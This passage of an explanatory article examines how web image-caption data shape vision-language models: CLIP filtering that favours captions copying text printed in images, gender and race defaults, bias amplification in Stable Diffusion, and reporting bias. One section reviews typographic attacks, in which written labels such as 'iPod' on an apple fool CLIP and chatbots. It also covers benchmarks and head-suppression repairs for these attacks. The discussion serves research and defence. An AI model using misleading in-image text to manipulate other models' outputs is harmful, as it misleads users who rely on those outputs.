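In Conceptual 12M, whose builders chose image-caption pairs using rules instead of CLIP, 6.2% of caption words exactly match words in the image, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. Part of the gap arises because fewer Conceptual 12M images contain text, but among images with text the match rate is still only 15.9%, compared with 28.2% in LAION-2B. The rules may themselves have removed some parrot captions, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the CLIP filter.

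Models seem to learn to read from ordinary alt text even without the filter. Lin and colleagues printed single words on plain backgrounds and scored how well each model matched the image to the same word as text. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from the web averaged 0.338, close to the 0.368 of a model trained on the filtered LAION-2B.

### Training new models on selected captions

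The best evidence comes from models that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B. Each subset had 3 million or 12 million image-caption pairs, and subsets of the same size had the same training settings. The image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, was either ResNet-50, an older design, or ViT-B, a vision transformer.

They tested each model on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, where it has to choose the right name for a photograph from 1,000 categories. Guessing would get 0.1% right. These are the results for 12 million pairs:

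| Training subset | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B | Average of 38 tasks, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 36.0% | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| Images without text | 40.9% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% | 21.8% |
| Images with text, no caption words match | 34.9% | 30.2% | 34.8% |
| Images with text, at least 30% match | 5.5% | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| Images with text, all caption words match | 1.7% | 2.1% | 11.2% |

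The last three rows are the most informative because all three subsets consist entirely of images with text, so the presence of text can't explain the difference between them. A model trained on captions that differ from the printed words does almost as well as one trained on random pairs, while a model trained on captions that repeat the printed words learns very little about objects.

Parrot captions also seem to do harm beyond taking up space in the dataset. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs whose captions matched no words in the image reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the 12 million pairs in the "images with text" subset gave only 12.9%. If that subset was a random sample, it had about 4.7 million pairs with no matching words, more than the first model had, plus some 7 million with parrot captions.

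Retraining on different data is the strongest grade of evidence, but this experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the copying. Lin and colleagues changed which image-caption pairs went into the training set, but not the captions. Captions that match the printed words tend to come with book covers and posters, while other captions may come with photographs that happen to have a watermark. Some of the drop on ImageNet must be due to the pictures, since a model learns little about dogs or teapots from a book cover, whatever its caption.

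Maini and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the two. They started with 180,000 captioned photographs, added image-caption pairs of one type at a time, and measured how accuracy on ten ImageNet categories changed. They reported the change in accuracy per million added pairs, averaged over three runs.

| Type of pair added | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph with its own caption | +0.23 |
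| The same, with the caption also printed on the photograph | +0.27 |
| The same, with an unrelated caption printed on the photograph | +0.24 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption printed on it | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture without text | −0.80 |

Printing the caption on a photograph did no harm as long as the photograph also showed what the caption described. If the printed words were the only connection between image and caption, the pair was as harmful as one with a wrong label. For learning about objects, the problem is therefore the roughly one-fifth of LAION's pairs that have no other connection, and the pair showing a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label is harmless. The experiment measured only object recognition, so it doesn't show whether the harmless pairs also teach a model to rely on text.

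### Better reading, worse recognition

Captions that repeat the words in an image can also help a model learn to read, which is a useful skill. Lin and colleagues trained another model, BLIP, which answers questions about pictures and captions them, on subsets of 3 million image-caption pairs. They then trained each version further on specific tasks. Two of the tasks in the table use ordinary photographs, and the other two, TextVQA and TextCaps, require the model to read words in the image. The caption scores measure how similar the model's captions are to ones written by people.

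| Training subset | Questions, ordinary photos | Questions, reading (TextVQA) | Captions, ordinary photos | Captions, reading (TextCaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 71.1% | 15.4% | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| Images without text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Images with text, no caption words match | 71.1% | 14.0% | 116.3 | 44.6 |
| Images with text, at least 30% match | 67.4% | 19.3% | 104.9 | 96.9 |

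Training on images that contain text hardly helped the model read unless the captions repeated that text. With these "parrot captions", its score for captions that require reading more than doubled, but its results on ordinary photographs got somewhat worse. With too many parrot captions, both reading and results on ordinary photographs got worse. Accuracy on the reading questions fell to 18.4% with the subset where erasing the text lowered CLIP scores the most, from a peak of 21.1% with a subset where the drop was smaller.

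These losses in performance are much smaller than those for CLIP on ImageNet, probably because the extra training on each task recovered some of what was lost. CLIP received no such training.

### The apple and the iPod

In March 2021, OpenAI published the best-known consequence of CLIP's ability to read words in images, which is that a written label can make it misclassify an object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label saying "iPod" on it. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been in the right one without the label. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes CLIP mistaking a dog for a pizza in the same way. OpenAI called these tricks typographic attacks. Alec Radford, who developed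 CLIP, had been the first to notice that it was learning to read.

Parrot captions offer a simple explanation for why CLIP can mistake an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. If most training images with "iPod" written on them had captions that mentioned an iPod, then the written word predicted the caption very well, and apples with that label were too rare to matter. But outsiders can't test this directly because they don't have CLIP's training data.

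*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 CLIP-style models with 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes. Each note had an unrelated handwritten word on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock, and the model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The researchers also tested the models on the same photographs with the words covered in the colour of the note. Accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on average when the words were visible.

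| Image encoder | Training data | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14-336 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | Google's WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The two CommonPool rows share the same encoder and original pool of pairs, so comparing them shows the effect of the filter. Selecting pairs with OpenAI's CLIP lowered accuracy by more than 17 points when the word was visible but made no difference when it was covered. A larger encoder trained on a larger pool showed the same gap, with an accuracy of 57.6% with the filter and 74.7% without it. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes CLIP's weakness on to models trained on the pairs it selects.

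I would expect a better model to be better at reading too, which could explain part of the gap.

The weakest models in the test, which had seen the least data, did no worse when the word was visible, presumably because they could hardly read it. But filtering doesn't have to produce this weakness. A different CommonPool filter, which kept pairs whose captions mention ImageNet categories, produced a model that scored 91.8% with the word visible.

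OpenAI's models did worst, and a CLIP filter can't be the reason, because CLIP didn't exist when OpenAI collected their training data. This result also seems to conflict with the finding by Lin and colleagues that the LAION-2B model reads single printed words better than OpenAI's does. But the two tests measure different things, since a model may recognise a word easily and still give more weight to the object next to it. Scores from two separately trained models also aren't exactly comparable.

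### Newer models

Models trained on LAION-2B still sometimes identify an object by the word written on it rather than by what it is. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested five of these models in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), using RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading written labels. The models chose the written word in 31 to 46% of cases.

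The same team, Liu, Ye and colleagues, then looked for the parts of the network responsible in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). Vision transformers contain attention heads, small units that each gather a particular kind of information from across the image. The team found that some heads respond to pictures of the same kind of object, such as mallards, while others respond to pictures that have only writing in common. When they stopped the second group from using information from the image, average accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 55.1% to 70.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.4 points. *Dyslexify* (2025) had introduced a similar repair, which reached 66.1% in the same comparison. Reading and recognising objects therefore seem to be largely separate skills inside these models, and developers can suppress reading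 without retraining.

Chatbots that accept images usually combine an image encoder with a language model, and a strong language model can correct some of the encoder's mistakes. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, a version of the open model LLaVA with 7 billion parameters got 58.4% right with the misleading word visible, and a version with 34 billion got 84.9%, though both use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336. GPT-4o got 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 91.1%. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

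Suppressing the reading heads also helps these combined systems much less. Liu and colleagues report that it raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by less than two points on questions where the model has to ignore misleading text. But they used a cruder method on these models, switching the heads off entirely, so the small gain doesn't prove that the encoder is no longer to blame.

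*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that logos and unrelated text, even text that doesn't name another object, can cause errors in CLIP, SigLIP-style models and chatbots. An image element that fooled one model kept up to 90% of its effect when used on another, which suggests that the models learned the same associations from similar web data.

CLIP may still be the best encoder for documents, even though it is the one most easily misled by printed labels. *Înţelegi Româneşte?* (2026), on models that answer questions in Romanian, compared the CLIP encoder from the LLaVA family with SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, and found CLIP far better at reading text and documents. The paper's tentative explanation is that CLIP preserves the fine visual detail that distinguishes letters, while the newer encoders concentrate on general meaning.

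### Filters that look for text

A stricter CLIP threshold doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Lin and colleagues grouped image-caption pairs by how far their CLIP scores fell when the text was removed from the image. The group with the largest falls had the highest average score, 0.376, but a ResNet-50 trained on it reached 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose without the text averaged 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 18.1%.

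T-MARS, a filter built by Maini and colleagues, covers the text in each image before calculating the CLIP score. It then drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs and keeps the original images from the rest for training. A photo of a wine bottle should pass because the bottle is still visible, but a plain book cover should not. In a set of 500 pairs sorted by hand, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption, but also 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the picture matched it.

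The researchers compared filters on 64 million LAION pairs, giving each model the same amount of training. Without further filtering, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 25.7%, removing images whose text overlapped with the caption gave 29.1%, and T-MARS gave 32.5%. On a pool not already filtered with CLIP, ordinary CLIP scores raised accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%, while T-MARS raised it to 33.0%.

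Lin and colleagues took the blunter approach of removing every image with detectable text. Further filtering left 107 million pairs. The model they trained on these scored 0.163 on the test with single printed words, about half of what OpenAI's CLIP scored. Their model got 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which had learned from almost four times as many pairs.

Recent developers use different approaches. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a filter that keeps images with almost no text or with large, clear text. It removed about 3.3 million of 39.1 million images, and only about 4,000 of the remaining images were in the large-text group. *TuringViT* (2026) starts with images from LAION-2B and another web dataset but generates new captions, then selects those that closely match the image. Others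 still select pairs at least partly by ordinary similarity scores. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), on a text-to-image model, reports dropping pairs that score below 0.20 with a multilingual version of CLIP, and the method in *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Neither step covers the text in the images before scoring, so both could favour parrot captions.

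Developers who want a model to read or write words keep such images on purpose. *MindVL* (2025) lists 14.3 million English examples from a LAION text collection among its data for teaching a model to read. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training an image generator on posters, banners and logos so that it would learn to draw legible text. The developers also printed words on varied backgrounds, which let them control the fonts, sizes and positions of the text.

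## Gender and race: what captions name and what they leave as the default

People leave some visible details out of captions, usually because they expect readers to assume them. A photograph of a man repairing a car might be captioned "mechanic at work", and one of a woman doing the same job "female mechanic at work". Both captions are accurate, but a model trained on many such images and captions can learn to associate "mechanic" by itself with pictures of men.

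Linguists call "female mechanic" marked because it names the person's gender, and "mechanic" unmarked because it leaves the default gender unsaid. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) trace the idea to Nikolai Trubetzkoy, who applied it to pairs of speech sounds in which one has a feature that the other lacks. Roman Jakobson extended it to meaning, where "lioness" is marked for sex and "lion" is not. Later writers applied it to social groups, and Deborah Tannen wrote that the unmarked form "carries the meaning that goes without saying".

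Joseph Greenberg thought that frequency makes a form unmarked, while Willi Mayerthaler thought that unmarked forms match the typical attributes of the speaker. Most nurses are women, so under Greenberg's theory, captions should specify gender mainly for male nurses. Under Mayerthaler's, the gender that captions specify depends on who writes them.

### Should alt text mention race and gender?

Since alt text should serve the same purpose as the image, its writers have to decide whether a person's race or gender is part of that purpose. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) point out that accessibility guidelines lack specifics on how to describe people's appearance. They interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and who therefore knew the problem both as readers of descriptions and as people being described.

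One argument for mentioning race is that readers may assume a person is white when a description leaves it out. Haben Girma, a deafblind human rights lawyer, has asked people not to skip race in image descriptions, because blind people so often tell her they had assumed she was white. If writers mention race only for people who aren't white, readers will reasonably conclude that everyone else is white.

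The main argument against naming gender or race in alt text is that the writer may guess wrong. Code4Lib's *You Got Your DEI in my Accessibility* (2022), the outline of a talk for librarians, asks whether screen reader users should have to share the mistakes a sighted person would make, and what to do when the person in the picture can supply a description. The task is even harder for software that writes alt text, since it usually has only the person's appearance to go on. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) compares how two types of organisation, including museums, decide whether to describe such characteristics and how they justify their policies.

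Captions skew training data when they state gender for some people and not for others. Consistency matters more than whether captions state gender at all. If every caption stated it, "mechanic" would hardly ever appear without a gendered word, and if none did, "mechanic" would be paired with whatever mix of men and women the photographs show.

### "A photo of a person"

Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP has a default person. They used FairFace, a collection of face photographs that crowd workers had labelled by race or ethnicity (seven groups), gender (two) and age (nine ranges). For each of 86,744 photographs, CLIP scored how well the image matched "a photo of a person" and texts that name a group, such as "a photo of a Black person". If the text that named no group scored highest, they counted the face as unmarked.

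In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with the same version of CLIP on three sets of faces. The table shows how often the plain text scored higher.

| Faces | FairFace, 2022 | FairFace, 2024 | UTKFace, 2024 | Synthetic faces, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9% | 54.1% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Black | 5% or less | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
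| Asian | under 1.5% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Men | 26.7% | 0% | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| Women | 15.2% | 0% | 11.6% | 6.6% |

The white default appears in every column. The synthetic faces test it best, because an image generator made Asian, Black and white versions of each of 100 starting faces, as both a man and a woman, and kept the clothing, background and proportions as similar as possible. So differences in how people photograph white and Black subjects can't explain the result.

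The evidence for a male default is much weaker. The default appears on UTKFace, reverses on the synthetic faces and is absent on FairFace, where the plain text was never the better match for either gender. Hausladen and colleagues used only adults from three racial groups, which may explain part of the difference from Wolfe and Caliskan's 2022 results. But even among women in their thirties, whose gender CLIP marked most often, Wolfe and Caliskan found that the plain text was the better match for 8.5%. The wording of the gender labels probably explains the rest of the difference. They used "a photo of a female person", which few people would write under a photograph, and warn that other prompts might give other results.

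In their test, text with no age label matched better than text with any age label for 57.9% of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under 10. CLIP also marked age earlier for women than for men. Among people in their fifties, it left age unmarked for 47.4% of the men and 25.3% of the women.

This looks like something CLIP would learn from captions, since people write "elderly woman" and "little boy" but seldom "35-year-old person". The racial result may also reflect the ambiguity of "white". It is a common colour word in captions, as in "white shirt" and "white background", so CLIP may connect "a white person" only weakly with faces of any kind. That would help explain why the plain text matches white faces better than "a white person" does.

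In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) looked for a default in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, beginning with "a front-facing photo of a person", then used CLIP vectors to measure how similar the images from different prompts were.

| Compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
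| Person from Europe | 0.71 |
| Person from North America | 0.68 |
| Man | 0.64 |
| Woman | 0.59 |
| Person from Africa | 0.43 |
| Person from Asia | 0.41 |
| Person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |

The gap between Europe and Asia is far larger than the small gap between men and women. There was a similar pattern within Oceania, where images of "a person from Oceania" resembled those of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) far more than those of Papua New Guineans (0.31). These similarity scores come from CLIP, which is a weakness because CLIP has defaults of its own, but Ghosh and Caliskan also compared the images by eye, and their judgements closely followed the scores.

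### Counting female mechanics

None of these tests looked at captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) were able to examine them in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* because they studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which learned from LAION's English pairs. They wanted to explain bias amplification, in which a model's output is more lopsided than its training data. Earlier researchers had reported it in several kinds of model, which is puzzling because training rewards a model for matching its data.

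For each of 62 occupations, from accountant to writer, Seshadri and colleagues took 500 random training pairs whose captions mention the occupation. They then had the model generate 500 images for each of four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of a mechanic"
- "A portrait photo of a mechanic"
- "A photo of a mechanic smiling"
- "A photo of a mechanic at work"

They kept images that showed a single face and used CLIP to classify it as a man's or a woman's, leaving out uncertain cases. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP's label matched the majority view 98% of the time.

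If T is the percentage of women in an occupation's training images and G the percentage in its generated images, the amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive number means that the generated images are further from an even split than the training images.

The paper illustrates the problem with round numbers for engineers. Women appear in 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. However, women appear in only 10% of the training images whose captions don't mention gender. Compared with those images, A is 40 − 40, or zero.

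Among captions that do mention gender, the figure for women is 40%. For the overall figure to be 25%, the example must have equally many captions of both kinds. With 200 images, that gives these counts:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption states gender | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Caption leaves gender out | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All images | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The caption writers stated gender for 80% of the women and 40% of the men. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state gender, and neither do the captions in the second row, so a model that had learned its captions perfectly would respond to that prompt by drawing a woman one time in ten.

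Real captions follow the same pattern. They state gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Across all 62 occupations, captions identify women as women less often when women make up a larger share of the training images (correlation −0.458). That fits Greenberg's theory that people mark whatever is less frequent.

Seshadri and colleagues counted a caption as stating gender if it contained a word such as "lady", a pronoun, or a first name that usually belongs to one gender. "Brad Draper, percussion teacher" therefore states gender, although its writer was only naming the teacher. The 68% and 30% figures include an unknown number of such names, so they are a better measure of how much captions reveal about gender than of how often writers choose to specify it, as in "female mechanic".

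### How much of the amplification is left

Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified gender imbalances by 12.57 points on average, compared with all training captions that mention the occupation. They then repeated the comparison with training captions more like the prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
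| Those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar to the prompt and without stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Leaving out captions that state gender removed 31% of the amplification in version 1.4. Choosing captions similar to the prompt removed more, because an occupation's name can mean several things. In random captions, "president" might refer to the head of a business association or a basketball team. Given the bare prompt, the model usually draws a national leader, often an American one, and the captions most similar to the prompt also refer to such leaders. Together, the two adjustments removed about two thirds of the amplification.

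The remainder varied by prompt, at 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could even reverse the majority gender. Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys in "portrait" images and 65.1% of those in "at work" images.

The figures for mechanics give an idea of how much the caption habit can explain for a single occupation. Women appear in 17.6% of the training images. If captions leave out gender for 32% of the women and 70% of the men, women should make up about 9% of the images whose captions don't state gender. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women at most 1.6% of the time on three of the four prompts, so the habit can explain about half of the drop. On the fourth prompt, "at work", it drew women 35.3% of the time, twice their share of the training images.

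Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions themselves as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because some captions stated gender, and the model generated the stated gender with 98.4% accuracy. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still low.

These averages leave out every case in which the majority switched between training and generation. Women appear in 65.2% of the training images for "supervisor" but in at most 18.3% of the generated ones. For "surgeon", their share rose from 30.2% in the training images to 82.5% in the images generated from two of the prompts. Neither shift counts as amplification, though both are clear departures from the training data. Caption habits don't obviously explain such reversals. CLIP's text encoder may contribute, since it learned what "surgeon" means from OpenAI's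 unpublished captions before Stable Diffusion used it.

Seshadri and colleagues compared matched subsets of captions but didn't retrain Stable Diffusion on captions with the gender words removed, which would have been a stronger test.

### Labelling 200 million people

A sample of 500 captions per occupation leaves out most of a dataset. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to label every visible person in LAION-400M, the 2021 predecessor of LAION-5B. They used the 375.7 million images they could download in September 2022, about nine tenths of the original.

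A detection program drew boxes around 276.8 million people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

For gender, three vision-language models each labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team picked 100,000 examples from boxes on which the models agreed, used most of them to train a smaller classifier, and ran it on everything. The classifier was right for 97.2% of the examples kept back for testing, but these were probably easier than average because the three models had already agreed on most of them. On two other collections, it agreed with the existing labels 95% and 90% of the time.

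The race and ethnicity labels are less certain. The team found its examples by searching captions for words and countries linked to each of seven groups, then again kept only those on which the models agreed. Two people checked 648 images. The classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with scores of 0.64 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So the classifier reproduces people's impressions fairly well, but those impressions differ a lot from person to person.

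Of the boxes, 42% were labeled male and 35% female. About 28% were labeled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black, and race was unclear for more than half. Girrbach and colleagues say the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default. This explanation is doubtful because the surplus is modest and the 2024 retest didn't consistently find a male default.

### Crime words and sexual terms

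The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels.

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
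| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these images as in the whole dataset, an increase of 206%. Among captions that weren't neutral in tone, 33% of those for images showing men were negative, compared with 21% for images showing women.

OpenAI had found a similar pattern in CLIP. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports a test in which CLIP classified 10,000 FairFace photographs, with "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" among the possible labels. CLIP applied one of these three labels to 16.5% of the photographs of men and 9.8% of those of women.

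However, a crime word in a caption doesn't necessarily describe the person in the picture. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "corruption", which could appear beside a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a minister. It also includes "battery", which more often refers to a power source than a crime, and "assassin", which is common in the titles of films and games. Many of the matches probably come from news photographs, in which case the figures partly reflect which events and countries the news covers. A model would still learn the association, whatever the reason for it.

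Almost as soon as LAION-400M appeared, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched it and found that even ordinary words such as "Latina" and "aunty" returned explicit pictures, many of them from pornographic sites. They then counted how many captions containing certain words also had sexual terms in the text or the image's address.

| Word in the caption | Captions | With a sexual term |
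|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These percentages may be too high. The terms included "hot", and if the search matched parts of words, it would also have counted every "photo" and "hotel". LAION's automatic flag marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" images as unsafe and another 2,291 as uncertain, although Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the flag was unreliable. They also gave no comparison figure for an ordinary word.

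Still, the pictures they found suggest another effect of markedness. Most people who post a photograph of a Latin American woman have no reason to write "Latina", but a pornographic site does, because its visitors search by ethnicity. Sites that name a group can then have an outsized influence on what a model associates with the name. Ghosh and Caliskan's results fit this explanation. A detector of sexual content gave Stable Diffusion's pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. But nobody has traced those pictures back to particular captions, so the scores show only that sexual content co-occurs with some nationalities more than others.

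### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues also measured how well the dataset predicts gender bias in models. They took more than 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each appear at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of images showing women among those that show only women or only men.

For CLIP, they measured whether the word's vector is closer to pictures of women (F) or pictures of men (M):

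$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

Here c is the word. The numerator is positive if the word is more strongly associated with women, and dividing by the spread of all the similarities puts different words on the same scale. For Stable Diffusion, 100 images were generated for each word and the women in them were counted.

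On the larger of the team's two word lists, a linear fit accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which photographs were used for the comparison, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. These CLIP models had trained on LAION-400M itself, and the versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, which the team expected to be similar. The fit was worse for a list with many adjectives, which often occur in captions that have nothing to do with people.

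The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with images of people who aren't white. This is unfortunate, since the white default is the more robust finding in CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues also don't report how often captions name a person's race, which would be the direct equivalent of the figures for mechanics. They found that images of white people are associated with general topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while other groups are associated with particular religions and sports. They think this confirms that white is the default, but they drew the topics from captions a model wrote for each person, so the result shows what is in the photographs rather than what web authors chose to mention.

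Women may be rare in images captioned "sailor" because people post few photographs of female sailors, or because the captions for those photographs leave out the word "sailor". Co-occurrence doesn't separate these two causes, and the straight line fits equally well in either case.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion exaggerates the bias in its training data, at least by the usual measure, while Girrbach and colleagues found that the model's bias can largely be predicted from the data. These findings are compatible because a model can exaggerate bias in a predictable way.

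Suppose that for every occupation the share of women in generated images is

$$G = 50 + 1.6\,(T - 50)$$

An occupation with 25% women in its training images then has 10% in its generated images, as in the engineer example, and one with 75% has 90%. The training data predict G perfectly, yet each occupation has an amplification of 15 points. Some of the real figures come close to this pattern. With the first prompt, the share of women among engineers fell from 20.6% in the training images to 2.6% in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output, while the share among hairdressers rose from 79.2% to 97%.

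Captioning habits could help explain why gender skew rises more steeply in the model's output than in the training data. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions that contain a given word, including those that state gender. If captions mostly state gender for whichever gender is in the minority, the images whose captions omit it will be consistently more skewed than the full set. The model's output for prompts that don't state gender will then be more skewed too, even if it closely follows the data.

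Researchers could test this directly on thousands of words using the labels for LAION-400M. They would only need to recalculate each word's share of women from captions that don't state gender, and check whether the slope gets closer to 1. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that it would for gender, though some exaggeration would probably remain.

### Image generators in 2026

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each model produced 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts, making 3,200 images across the two models. Face-analysis software then estimated the gender and race of the people in them.

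| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two models have opposite defaults for gender but the same one for race. The software classified 96.9% of the people from OpenAI's model and 95.9% of those from Google's as white. Google's model produced no one classified as Black in 1,600 images, and OpenAI's produced 38. The white category covers some variation in skin tone, particularly in Google's images, but nearly 90% of the people from OpenAI's model had skin in the two lightest of six types.

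These results can't all be attributed to alt text. Neither company has published its training data, and both may adjust their models or rewrite users' prompts in ways that affect who appears. If captions alone set the default, two models that learned from roughly the same web would be unlikely to differ by 64 points in how often they draw men. OpenAI's model also switched from mostly men to mostly women when the prompt was "someone", which a simple rule about unmarked words would not predict. The white default is easier to connect with captions, because it appears in both of these models and in CLIP and the older Stable Diffusion. But white people are also the largest group in the photographs, and the audit can't separate the two explanations.

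Making models larger doesn't reliably reduce bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on two tasks in which a misleading association can cause mistakes. One is to recognise blonde hair, which is much rarer on men than on women in photographs of celebrities. The other is to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst.

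Larger models tended to do better on the hair task, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but on the car task the correlation was only 0.05. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse on hair and about four points worse on cars, on average. The amount and selection of training data predicted performance more consistently than model size did. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the car task, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%.

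These tests are narrow, and only the hair task involves people. Results on that task were usually worst for blond men, and the spelling in the prompts may have contributed. The prompts used "blonde", which English writers have traditionally used for women, so a model that had learned this distinction from captions might be less likely to apply the word to men.

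## What captions leave out: position, number, negation and time

Besides gender and race, people often leave position, number, absence and time out of captions. Few people write that a mug is on the table, since mugs usually are, or count the chairs around the table, or list what the room doesn't contain. A model trained on captions therefore gets few examples of the words for these things.

### Murder and breathing

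In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term reporting bias for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. They studied programs that collect general knowledge from text and treat frequent claims as more likely to be true. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Writers described people as late fifteen times as often as on time. One program extracted nearly a million claims that people have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 that they have spleens.

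Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. So people mention how many legs a man has if he has one, but not if he has two. A careful reader can still recover some of what is missing, because "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have them. A program that only counts statements would treat that sentence as evidence that trees lack branches.

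Language models estimate how common something is somewhat better than counting its mentions in text does. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that the models give better estimates for common things that people seldom mention, but overestimate very rare ones.

### Why a helpful writer omits them

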